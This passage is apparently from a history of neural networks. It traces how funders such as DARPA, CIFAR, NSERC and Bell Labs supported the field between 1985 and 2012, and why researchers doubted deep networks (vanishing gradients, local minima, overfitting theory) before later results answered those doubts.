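Sixty people attended a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara in 1985. The next year, 160 went to a similar meeting at Snowbird, Utah, and the organisers had to turn some applicants away. Widrow, who had spent about twenty years on antennas and signal processing, was in the audience when a speaker mentioned his 1963 work. Nobody recognised him, so he put up his hand and introduced himself.

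In June 1987 a conference in San Diego drew between 1,500 and 2,000 people. That November about 750 gathered in Denver for the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS, which later became one of the main conferences in machine learning. Its full title added "Natural and Synthetic" because it was meant for people who studied brains as well as people who built machines.

Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT's business school estimated that the number of neural-network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In 1990 they surveyed 700 researchers in the field. About 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Only 5% came from psychology and cognitive science, where much of the revival had begun. Three-quarters of the respondents had entered the field since 1984, so the figures mostly describe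 people who joined during the boom, not those who had kept the work going before it.

### The DARPA study

The boom put pressure on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA) to decide whether neural networks deserved substantial funding. It had already funded a little work, including research reported in Saund's *Dimensionality-Reduction Using Connectionist Networks* (1987) and done at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the home of the approach's best-known critics. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager, asked for proposals and received almost 300 papers. He then commissioned a national review, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), one of the few official attempts to forecast the future of neural networks.

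Widrow directed the study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman told them to ask what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew this, and what other methods could do the same job. The panel that drew up the spending plan included Widrow, Hopfield, Grossberg and Rumelhart. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but they and their colleagues stood to benefit from the funding.

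Even so, the assessment of existing applications was sober. The panels reviewed 77 and found only four in regular use:

- a program that judged the risk of bank loans
- a monitor for a light-bulb production line
- a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words
- a device with a single artificial neuron that cleaned up signals on long-distance telephone lines

The last of these was the greatest commercial success.

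MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured networks by their number of connections and by how many connections a machine could process per second. Existing simulators processed about 10 million per second, and the study's panels estimated that a fly's nervous system processed a billion. The panels expected new technology to reach a trillion within five or six years and put much of their hope in special chips and optical devices. They were right that computing power was holding the subject back, but the first decisive successes came on graphics processors, which the overview did not cover. The overview called for tests on realistic databases, but it projected the growth of hardware in detail and made no similar projection for training data.

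The study's overview predicted that neural networks would "find a niche" beside conventional computing and symbolic AI, and called it highly unlikely that they would replace either. In his foreword, Lupo gave his personal view that they would be the next major advance in computing technology. Lupo was closer to the truth, although neither forecast gave a date. The overview also warned that nobody knew how training time would grow on large, practical problems.

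The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. According to a press report that Olazaran cites, Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* put the suggested sum at more than $400 million. DARPA approved $33 million. This was meant to last 28 months according to Olazaran, two years according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, and 17 months according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), which puts the annual funding between $14 million and $23 million.

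Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, said the programme rested on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and admitted that existing theory was not good enough to support this belief. This was an early statement of the case for scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, data and computation. But DARPA's programme was small and short, and the idea needed decades.

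By 1989 the National Science Foundation, the Air Force, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the European Community and several European governments also had programmes on neural networks. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland's group had sent a report to DARPA, and later to the National Science Foundation, arguing that the approach had received far too little money for at least a decade. Nearly all the new support arrived after the Boltzmann machine and backpropagation, so it paid for the field's expansion and not for the ideas that had revived it.

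### Hinton's move to Toronto

Hinton had left the United States by then. Haigh explains in *Communications of the ACM* that he went partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. His own experiments at Carnegie Mellon had depended on a Navy contract. Hinton says he came to Canada in 1987 partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship, which let him pursue his research alongside teaching at the University of Toronto (interview with Do, 2025, in CIFAR's magazine *Reach 2025*). He was one of the exceptions to the general pattern, because he wrote his review of connectionist learning methods from Toronto's computer science department.

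CIFAR started its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, in 1983. The institute's timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*, places Hinton among the programme's first researchers, four years before he says he joined. It lists the programme's main achievements over the next decade as advances in computer vision and in knowledge representation, a central concern of symbolic AI. CIFAR gave Hinton valuable time and security, but these records do not show that it had chosen neural networks over other approaches in the 1980s. It did not start a programme devoted to them until 2004.

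### The Bell Labs digit reader

The most useful network of the period came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Larry Jackel, who later made the bet with Vapnik, spoke to the DARPA panels in November 1987 about the laboratory's view of funding. From the mid-1980s his colleagues worked on recognizing handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. It was a good problem to choose because there are only ten digits, yet people write them in so many ways that hand-coded rules soon fail. The laboratory also designed special chips to run its networks.

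LeCun joined the work, and Yoshua Bengio later took part as a postdoctoral researcher. Reading the amount on a cheque was harder than reading one digit, because people often run their digits together. The team's system tried several ways of cutting the amount into characters, scored the pieces with a convolutional network, and chose the reading with the best overall score.

After successful field trials, the manufacturer NCR built neural networks trained with backpropagation into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. In ten years, backpropagation had gone from toy problems to routine use in banks. This success did not settle whether neural networks were the best general approach, because reading digits was a narrow task with an unusually good supply of labelled examples.

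### What the payers wanted

Most of these organisations paid for the work for reasons other than acquiring artificial intelligence. The Navy office that funded the San Diego and Carnegie Mellon work dealt with personnel and training, so it had an obvious use for research on how people learn. The Postal Service wanted to sort mail, and the manufacturer that owned the light-bulb monitor wanted its production line to stop when something went wrong.

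CIFAR's programme had AI in its title, but its early backers had varied interests. The institute's first three donors were a wine company, a family foundation and Spar Aerospace. Its research council discussed neuroscience, vision, perception and robotics at a planning meeting in 1982. According to CIFAR, its president told Canada's House of Commons in 1985 that AI and robotics would be vital for the country's part in a space station.

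DARPA was buying weapons technology. Lupo managed a project on automatic target recognition, and the study was part of a wider effort to improve conventional weapons. One network his panels examined filled in the outline of a tank behind two trees. Another used sonar to distinguish a metal cylinder from a rock, which was practice for finding mines on the sea floor.

The Los Angeles Times described the resulting programme as the development of "an artificial intelligence computer". DARPA's own plan used the term differently, counting symbolic AI among the established methods that neural networks had to beat. One of the plan's three goals was to compare neural networks with those methods on tasks such as recognising targets and continuous speech.

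## Who kept the work going from 1995 to 2012, and who paid

Money from the 1980s boom lasted into the mid-1990s. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) report in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that DARPA's first programme on neural networks was budgeted for about two years but grew into a larger one that ran for eight years in all. That puts its end at around 1996. DARPA did not announce another programme devoted to neural networks until 2009. Alspector and Dietterich, who wrote their history with DARPA's support, call the interval "a bit of a downturn". In those years a few small groups carried on with money from research councils, charities, companies and a military robot project.

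### The slump of the 1990s

AI as a whole was shrinking too. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Haigh found no sign that universities stopped teaching AI or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

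These figures are a poor measure of how neural networks in particular fared. The slump began when companies lost interest in expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. By then, many neural-network researchers were avoiding the AI label and going to their own conferences.

The grants listed in Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) show how company funding changed for one group. Between 1988 and 1991, Apple and DuPont gave Hinton a total of US$262,500 for work on neural networks. From 1992 to 2006 he lists only two companies, a financial firm and an Ontario electricity company, which gave about $10,000 each. The next is Microsoft, which gave an unsolicited $10,000 in 2007. Hinton also taught tutorials on neural networks almost every year from 1987 to 1999, but lists none from 2000 to 2006. He spent part of that time setting up a new research unit, so falling demand may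 not be the only reason. But the grants suggest that industry had stopped paying for work on neural networks well before most academics gave up on it.

### The end of the Bell Labs group

AT&T's breakup in 1995 and 1996 affected the Bell Labs researchers who had built the cheque reader. Lucent Technologies took over AT&T's equipment business and Bell Labs, and AT&T started a new laboratory modelled on the old one. AT&T's telephone monopoly had once paid for Bell Labs' basic research, the Star-Ledger noted, but the new laboratory had no such monopoly to fund it.

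LeCun ran a department at AT&T's new laboratory from early 1996 to early 2002. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* (2021), he did no work on neural networks in those years. He worked with Léon Bottou on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. A long paper on the cheque reader came out in 1998, so his break was not complete, though banks were already using the system by then. LeCun later said that people like him "were sometimes seen as marginal crazy people". He also recalled joking with Hinton and Bengio about a "deep learning conspiracy" that other researchers would one day accept. These recollections date from after deep learning had succeeded, but his six years on other work suggest that the discouragement was real.

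LeCun's department also employed Vapnik. LeCun's website lists the support vector machine among the achievements of this department and of Jackel's earlier one at Bell Labs. The same small organisation had therefore produced both the most successful neural network of the 1990s and the method that did most to displace neural networks, and its managers did not have to choose between them.

Most of the department left in early 2002. A group photograph taken just before the departures shows nine people. LeCun records that four of them, including Vapnik and Bottou, were working at the Princeton laboratory of the Japanese company NEC in 2006. LeCun joined the laboratory in 2002 but moved to New York University a year later.

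### Hinton's group in Toronto and London

In the mid-1990s Hinton's group was about the size of an ordinary university laboratory. An old web page, the University of Toronto's *Neural Network Research Group*, lists three faculty members, two visitors, one postdoctoral researcher, six graduate students and two staff. Much of their work was close to statistics, so a sceptic about neural networks could still have found plenty in it worth funding. Their projects included Bayesian inference, which makes predictions by weighing many possible networks instead of picking one, and a collection of data for comparing learning methods. One of the faculty members, Robert Tibshirani, was a statistician.

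Hinton's main funder in Canada was the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal body that funds university science. It gave him $82,500 a year from 1996, rising to about $120,000 from 2002. Three of its four- or five-year grants, the first beginning in 1996 and the last ending in 2012, totaled about $1.5 million. The grants did not require him to develop a product quickly, and they continued through the years when companies gave almost nothing.

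The largest award on Hinton's list came from the Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, which in 1998 committed £10 million over ten years to a new computational neuroscience unit at University College London. Hinton was the unit's founding director, but he went back to Toronto in 2001, so most of the money supported other people's research. Because the unit studied how brains compute, its funding is not evidence that the foundation expected neural networks to succeed in engineering.

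When Hinton returned, the Canadian government gave him a research chair worth $200,000 a year for seven years. Two other public funds added $487,714 for computers and software. Seventeen of his doctoral students finished between 1996 and 2012, an average of one a year. None finished from 1999 to 2001, and only one did from 2005 to 2008. With so few people trained, losing one or two senior researchers could have set the field back years.

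In 2002 Hinton published a quicker way to train relatives of the Boltzmann machine. In 2006 his group used it to train deep networks one layer at a time, which attracted new interest in the subject. The group's best-known results, in speech in 2009 and image recognition in 2012, followed from that work.

### LeCun and the off-road robots

After LeCun arrived in New York, his main known source of funding was a DARPA robot programme. Larry Jackel, who managed the programme, had headed LeCun's old department at Bell Labs and had bet against Vapnik in 1995.

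Jackel described the idea in a 2004 talk, *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. DARPA's existing off-road vehicles used lasers or pairs of cameras to measure the distance to nearby objects, then drew a map of safe and unsafe ground. They could see only about 100 feet ahead, so they drove into dead ends. Programmers also had to write separate software for each kind of obstacle. Jackel pointed out that his dog, with eyes about two inches apart and no laser, got around much better.

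He then described an experiment by a small company, Net-Scale Technologies. Its researchers fitted two cameras to a radio-controlled toy truck and drove it while recording the video and the driver's steering commands. They trained a convolutional network to produce the right command for each image, then let the truck steer itself through an alley full of junk in a New Jersey backyard. The researcher who made the video said the truck did better in the tight spaces than he could.

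Eight years before the ImageNet result, Jackel told his audience that a learning problem of this size "might now be tractable" because computers had become faster, and he backed the idea with DARPA funding. But he was talking about steering a vehicle and made no prediction about AI in general.

The programme, called Learning Applied to Ground Robots, gave each of eight teams between $2 million and $3 million over three years, according to Scientific American's *No Directions Required*. LeCun led the university side of one team and worked with Net-Scale's chief executive, Urs Muller. Every team received the same robot so that the teams could concentrate on software. At the last event, in San Antonio, LeCun's robot drove through a crowd of spectators. One part of its software checked six times a second for obstacles within 15 feet, while another analysed more distant ground about once a second.

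The best teams' robots ran 2.5 times as fast as they had with the standard software, but LeCun did not know whether DARPA would fund more work. He told Scientific American that some of the new techniques had great potential and that dropping them would be a waste.

Jackel knew LeCun's work firsthand, so personal trust may have mattered as much here as it did in Canada. But he could compare that work with the work of seven other teams. DARPA was paying for better robots, and using a convolutional network was one way to build them.

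### Montreal and Lugano

Bengio had gone to the University of Montreal after Bell Labs. His group worked closely with Hinton's, and Hinton lists at least six lectures there between 2000 and 2009. In 2006 Bengio and three colleagues published a study that followed up the Toronto method of training deep networks one layer at a time. CIFAR was one of his supporters, and DARPA later became another.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, had Swiss and European public grants and took no part in the Canadian CIFAR programme. Haigh lists it with the groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York as one of the four that developed new kinds of networks before 2012. Popular accounts that credit Canada alone with keeping neural networks alive usually leave it out. The group produced new neural-network methods for years without CIFAR's money, which matters when judging how important CIFAR was.

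### CIFAR's programme of 2004

Hinton's first CIFAR fellowship ended when he left for London in 1998. After he returned to Toronto, he organised two workshops with CIFAR, one in 2002 on the future of machine learning and one in Vancouver in December 2003 on neural computation. In 2003 CIFAR gave him $10,000 to write a proposal for a full programme, to be called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception.

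*Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) names Bengio and the computer-vision researcher David Fleet among those who joined Hinton in making the proposal. They proposed to use several disciplines to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and then to use the findings to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans". Their stated aim did not include beating support vector machines or any other rival, and they set no date for having working machines.

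Mel Silverman, who recommended new programmes to CIFAR, met about 15 of the scientists in a Vancouver hotel. He had trained as a physician, and most computer scientists would have told him that the idea was foolish. More than a decade later, he recalled that the group went quiet when Hinton spoke, which he took as a sign of Hinton's standing. He also liked the group's ambition and willingness to risk its reputation. If his memory is accurate, he based his judgment mainly on the people.

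Accounts of the programme's budget differ. Hinton's grant list shows $2.5 million for the first five years and another $2.5 million for a renewal in 2009, or $500,000 a year. These are presumably Canadian dollars, since he marks American dollars separately elsewhere in the list. A figure of $10 million over ten years also circulates, which is twice as high and may include CIFAR's own costs. Hinton directed the programme and listed the awards as grants, so his figure is probably the best guide to what the researchers had to spend.

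Several other payers were giving similar or larger amounts:

| Payer | What the money supported | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatsby Foundation | The neuroscience unit in London | 1998–2008 | £10 million | £1 million |
| Canadian government | Hinton's research chair | Seven years from 2002 | $1.4 million | $200,000 |
| NSERC | Hinton's main research grant | 2007–2012 | $610,000 | $122,000 |
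| CIFAR | The whole 2004 programme | First five years | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| DARPA | LeCun's robot team | Three years | US$2–3 million | US$0.7–1 million |

CIFAR had to divide its money among researchers at many universities. Sandusky names eleven early members, including LeCun, Bengio and Andrew Ng. If CIFAR had split the whole budget among these eleven and spent nothing on meetings, each would have received about $45,000 a year, which might have supported a student or two but would not have paid for a laboratory.

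Much of CIFAR's funding paid for contact between people who worked far apart. Hinton lists seventeen CIFAR workshops from 2004 to April 2012, or about two a year. Their subjects included human motion, attention and inhibitory interneurons (nerve cells that quieten other nerve cells). One in May 2011 covered using graphics processors for machine learning. Only one, in December 2011, had "deep learning" in its title.

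A summer school began in 2005 with 28 students chosen by competition. The timetable of the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists Hinton and Bengio teaching deep networks, and other lecturers teaching biological vision and optical illusions. Students who came to learn about vision could therefore also learn how to train a deep network. This training may have been the programme's most useful product, since so few laboratories taught the subject.

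CIFAR fellowships also gave their holders time for research. Hinton later said at a symposium in Toronto that money for full-time research had let him get a foothold in neural networks, according to the Vector Institute's *AI community celebrates Dr. Geoffrey Hinton at Evolution of Deep Learning Symposium*. The remark probably applies to his first fellowship, in 1987, at least as much as to the 2004 programme.

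### DARPA's Deep Learning programme

Five years after CIFAR, DARPA called for proposals with a more specific aim. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quotes the call at length. Drones were producing more video than military analysts could watch, and DARPA wanted machines to help. It classed support vector machines and two-layer neural networks together as "shallow" methods and asked for systems with more layers.

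DARPA gave the example of a program that learns to recognise horses and then has to recognise cows. A shallow program would need many labelled pictures of horses, and would then have to start almost from the beginning with cows. A deep program could form a general concept of furry, four-legged animals in its higher layers, and would then need far fewer pictures of cows. DARPA predicted that a deep program would form such concepts "on its own, even without labels".

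This was a technical forecast that anyone could later check. DARPA was right that extra layers would be valuable and that a network could reuse features from one task in another. It was too optimistic about how soon networks could do without labels. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Learning from unlabelled data became central only afterwards, most obviously in language models. The Register's reporter treated the plan as a joke about a war on livestock, which gives some idea of how deep learning could look to an outsider in 2009.

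DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) dates the start of the programme to 2010, presumably because the research began some months after the call. The programme funded researchers at Stanford, New York University, the University of Montreal, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Berkeley. One of their papers, on a network that could analyse both photographs and sentences, won an award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2011. DARPA does not name the University of Toronto, where Hinton's students built AlexNet, among the universities.

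DARPA now says that the programme produced many of the techniques behind the rise of modern AI, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The 2009 call is better evidence of foresight, since DARPA issued it before the main successes in image recognition. But the call came three years after the first papers on training deep networks layer by layer, so DARPA was following a small body of published results that CIFAR did not have in 2004.

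DARPA also funded other approaches, so it did not need to know which one would succeed. In 2002 it began a programme to uncover terrorist networks, which led to new ways of combining probability with logic. In 2003 it began another, to build an office assistant that could learn, and some of that programme's researchers later founded the company behind Siri. Both programmes used machine learning, but neither depended on deep networks.

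### Did CIFAR foresee the outcome?

CIFAR's *Our Story* lists "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence" among the institute's successes. It says that Hinton was already convinced of the potential of neural networks when he came to CIFAR, and that the programme's members then confirmed his conviction. Even by this account, CIFAR's part was to take seriously a forecast Hinton had already made.

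In a 1992 Scientific American article, which Sandusky quotes, Hinton, then a CIFAR fellow, wrote that research on artificial networks would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution had found, and that many new applications would then become possible. Anyone at the institute could have read the article, but its forecast gave no date, so it would have been little help in deciding whether 2004 was the right year to spend money.

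CIFAR took a risk by approving the first $2.5 million two years before the 2006 papers, when many computer scientists would have advised against it. The renewal was safer because deep networks were attracting attention by then, though it still came several years before the ImageNet result. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men’s Dreams* gives the usual account, that CIFAR paid for neural networks when they were "anything but fashionable". That account is correct but incomplete, and the article also places LeCun at the University of Toronto, although he was in New York when the programme began.

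One risky programme's success is weak evidence of foresight when an institute runs many. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* describes the programme as one of 14 at CIFAR in about 2016. The institute has also supported research on population health, child development, cosmology and well-being. Some of this work was influential too, which suggests that CIFAR was good at choosing people. But CIFAR chose which successes to put on its website, and an outsider would need a list of the programmes that led nowhere to assess its judgement.

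CIFAR's history also suggests that it had no settled view of neural networks. Its first AI programme had covered robotics and symbolic methods as well. It returned to the subject in 2004 at the request of a former fellow who wanted a programme about brains and vision. Silverman could have been right to approve the programme even if neural networks had never beaten their rivals, because the researchers might still have learned something useful about sight.

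Backing a person has an advantage when most experts are wrong. A panel of leading machine-learning researchers, if CIFAR had asked one, would probably have said that neural networks would not overtake support vector machines, but Silverman's test did not depend on their opinion. Relying on that test could also have gone badly, since many respected scientists have persuaded colleagues to follow them into projects that failed.

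The work would probably have continued without CIFAR. Hinton had his chair, his NSERC grant and his computers before the programme began. In 2002, when he had no CIFAR fellowship, he published the training method used for the 2006 networks. LeCun had DARPA funding, and Schmidhuber's group had its own sources in Europe. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton credits both NSERC and CIFAR for the research from 1987 to 2017. NSERC's steady grants have attracted much less attention than CIFAR's support, perhaps because routine funding makes a less interesting story than a bold decision.

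Without the CIFAR programme, the work might well have gone more slowly. Hinton said in 2014 that the programme "was crucial" because it put the best people in contact with one another. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) takes the remark from CIFAR's own magazine, where Hinton was unlikely to criticise the programme. But he gave a specific reason, and later events are consistent with it. The groups in Toronto and Montreal both published on layer-by-layer training in 2006, and three of the five universities in DARPA's later programme were home to CIFAR members: LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Ng at Stanford. By 2009, DARPA could ask for proposals on deep learning and expect several established groups to reply.

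## Why machine learning turned away from neural networks after 1995

In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers moved to other methods, chiefly the support vector machine, which was easier to use and came with a theory of why it worked. The groups that DARPA could fund in 2009 were exceptions. Most researchers also had three technical arguments against deep networks: training would stall in the lower layers, it would end in a poor local minimum, and a network with so many parameters would do badly on new examples. These difficulties were real, but researchers mistakenly treated them as proof that deep networks could not work. By about 2000 this attitude seems to have been influencing which papers conferences accepted.

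### Support vector machines

Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that when she joined the Bell Labs group behind the cheque reader, everybody was working on neural networks, and her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building hardware for them. Vapnik shared her office and was promoting a method he had invented in the 1960s that grew into the support vector machine. Boser decided to program Vapnik's method in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley.

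The method draws a boundary between two classes of examples. Many boundaries may separate them, and Vapnik's method picks the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 or −1. The program then solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here w is a list of connection strengths, w·x is the same weighted sum that a perceptron computes, and b is a constant. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. The quantity ½‖w‖² is shaped like a bowl, and each constraint cuts off part of the bowl with a flat wall. The part that remains has a single lowest point. Mathematicians call such problems convex. Two laboratories with the same data and settings will get the same answer, whereas a neural network that starts from different random connection strengths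 usually ends up with different final strengths each time.

A flat boundary cannot compute XOR from the inputs alone, but Vapnik suggested also giving the machine products of the inputs. With inputs of 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR, so one trainable layer is enough once the product is available. But a picture of 784 pixels has over 300,000 pairs of pixels to multiply. Guyon proposed a shortcut, the "kernel trick". The method only has to compare examples with one another, and (x·z)² compares x and z on all their pairwise products using just one weighted sum and a squaring. Vapnik resisted at first because the trick's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway and it worked.

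In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik published a later version of the support vector machine that allowed some examples to fall on the wrong side of the boundary and still had a single best solution. Even Hinton, in his 2012 lecture, granted that support vector machines needed less expertise than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. He criticized them for learning only one layer, so that somebody had to choose the features in advance by choosing a kernel.

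### Training signals that fade

The first objection concerned the lower layers of a deep network. At each layer on the way down, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the strength of a connection and by the slope of a unit's curve. Most networks of the time used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any total input into a number σ between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), which is never more than 0.25. Through ten layers, the slopes alone therefore multiply the signal by at most

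0.25¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one millionth. The upper layers learn while the lowest ones stay close to their random starting values.

Stronger connections can offset the loss, but they also push units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid curve. At a total input of 4 the slope is about 0.018, so a connection of strength 4 passes on about 7% of the signal. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber, analysed the problem in a 1991 thesis. This was the best supported of the three objections because anyone who tried to train a deep network with sigmoid units was likely to run into the problem.

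The objection applied to a particular kind of unit and a particular way of starting the training, and both could change. The pre-training of 2006 was one way around it. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Xavier Glorot and Bengio (2010) then worked out how large the random starting weights should be to keep signals about the same size from one layer to the next.

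Another remedy was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. While the unit is active its slope is exactly 1, so ten active units in a row do not shrink the signal. Fukushima used this unit in 1969, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, but it took about forty years to become common. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added shortcuts that carry signals past layers and trained a network 152 layers deep, leaving little of the original objection.

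### Poor local minima

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so it has no local minima that are worse than the global one. A neural network's error can have many, and training can get stuck in one because it only moves toward lower error. In 1995, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the error of even one sigmoid neuron can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with its number of inputs. According to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), researchers in the early 2000s widely presumed that backpropagation could not find the best weights, and so expected learned features to perform worse than handcrafted ones.

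The number of local minima is a poor guide to how bad they are. In a network with one layer of 800 hidden units, reordering the units changes the parameter settings but not what the network computes, so every good solution has more than 10¹⁹⁷⁶ equally good copies. The proof by Auer and colleagues also relied on training examples that no setting of the neuron could fit perfectly. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the neuron had no local minimum worse than the best one when some setting could fit the examples perfectly.

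LeCun (2007) argued the opposite in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, presented at a NIPS workshop that December. He agreed that training was unreliable when a network had just enough units for its task, but advised making the network much larger than necessary and constraining it in other ways. He remarked that the field had learned this from support vector machines. Large networks still had many local minima, he said, but most were equivalent, and training gave "very consistent results". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had found much the same with tiny networks in 1986. LeCun's evidence came from far larger networks, though he still had no proof.

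Later work gave a partial explanation. A local minimum must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 1,000 directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance that all would curve up would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Most flat points would be saddle points, which curve down in at least one direction and so offer a way out. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points were the main obstacle in large networks, and that any local minima tended to have errors close to the best possible.

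The directions in a real network are not independent of one another, as coin tosses are, and the mathematical versions of the argument depend on strong assumptions. But experimental results had convinced most people anyway. "In the end, what people were convinced by were not theorems," LeCun told Communications of the ACM.

### Too many parameters

The third objection came from statistics, and it had the most elaborate theory behind it. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat gave the best-known version in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They imagined training the same kind of model on many different samples of data, and split its average squared error on new cases into three parts:

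expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how far the predictions scatter from one training sample to another. Suppose the true answer is 10. A flexible network trained on three different samples might predict 4, 10 and 16, which gives no bias but a variance of 24. A rigid model that always predicts 8 is never exactly right, but it has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its average squared error is much lower.

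Geman and his co-authors argued that flexible networks would need impractically large training sets unless their designers built in much of the answer. They judged current networks "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", whatever hardware ran them. They underestimated what the same basic method could do with more data and computing power, but the success of convolutional networks supported their claim that built-in structure mattered.

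Vapnik's theory turned the worry into a formula. With probability at least 1 − η, as Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, told NIPS in 1991, every setting of a learning machine satisfies

test error < training error + √[(h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln η) / l]

Here l is the number of training examples and h is the machine's capacity, now called its VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the machine could label in every possible way. For a single threshold unit with n inputs, h is n + 1. For a network with several layers, the number of parameters roughly approximates h, though the true value may be higher.

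With 60,000 training images and η set at 0.05, a machine with a capacity of 600 gets an added term of about 0.25, so its test error will probably be at most 25 percentage points above its training error. At a capacity of 60,000, the added term rises to √(ln 2 + 1), or about 1.30. The formula then gives no information, because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 at that capacity would take about eight billion images.

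LeNet-5, a convolutional network that LeCun's group described in 1998, had about 60,000 parameters and was trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It misread fewer than 1% of the 10,000 test digits. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reported that a fully connected network trained on 50,000 images misread only 1.6% of the test digits, even though its layer sizes imply over 600,000 parameters, at least twelve for each training image.

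These results do not contradict Vapnik's theorem. The formula gives an upper limit on error that must hold for every possible task, including one with randomly assigned labels, where no machine could do well on new examples. Recognizing handwritten digits is a much easier task. In 1991 Vapnik wrote only that a perfect score on too few training examples "does not guarantee a small probability of error". That is a reason to test a network on new data, but it does not imply that the network will fail.

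Vapnik also used his theory to improve neural networks. On a collection of postal digits, a five-layer network had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with about 2.5% for people. Methods based on controlling capacity cut the network's error to about 4%, and one that refitted the model around each new digit cut it to 3.3%.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) blames a "misapplication of statistical learning theory" for making overfitting look unavoidable and keeping researchers working with small models. Researchers should have learned from the support vector machine not to judge the risk of overfitting by counting parameters. A support vector machine that compares 784-pixel images by products of up to nine pixels implicitly uses more than 10²⁰ features. Vapnik (1999) explained in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that the support vector machine "dramatically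 increases dimensionality" and relies on a wide margin to control generalisation. Neural networks had no equally convincing substitute for the margin, although theorists had begun to prove results that depended on the size of a network's connection strengths rather than their number.

The statistician Leo Breiman saw the gap between theory and practice. His 1995 essay *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* listed questions on which he had heard conflicting stories, including "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" and why backpropagation did not head for a poor local minimum. Breiman took it as given that these failures did not happen and asked why. An attentive reader in 1995 could therefore have known that neural networks often worked despite the theoretical grounds for worry.

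Breiman's first question is still largely unanswered. Communications of the ACM's *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?* says that the question has come to drive the theory of deep learning. The article introduces an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs with random labels. The networks memorised the labels perfectly, so they had enough capacity to overfit. When trained on the true labels with the same method, the same networks performed well on new pictures. An explanation that considers only the network's size and the training method cannot account for both outcomes.

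Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later enlarged networks step by step in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) and found that test error could fall, rise and then fall again. Error peaked near the size at which a network could only just fit its training examples. A plausible reason is that a network of this size has very few ways to fit every example, including those with mistakes, and these tend to be contorted. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find a smooth one. Geman and his co-authors had described the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

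Theorists can derive this curve for simple models. For networks of practical size, many solutions fit the training data, and there is no generally accepted explanation of why training leads to ones that also work on new data.

### The bets of 1995

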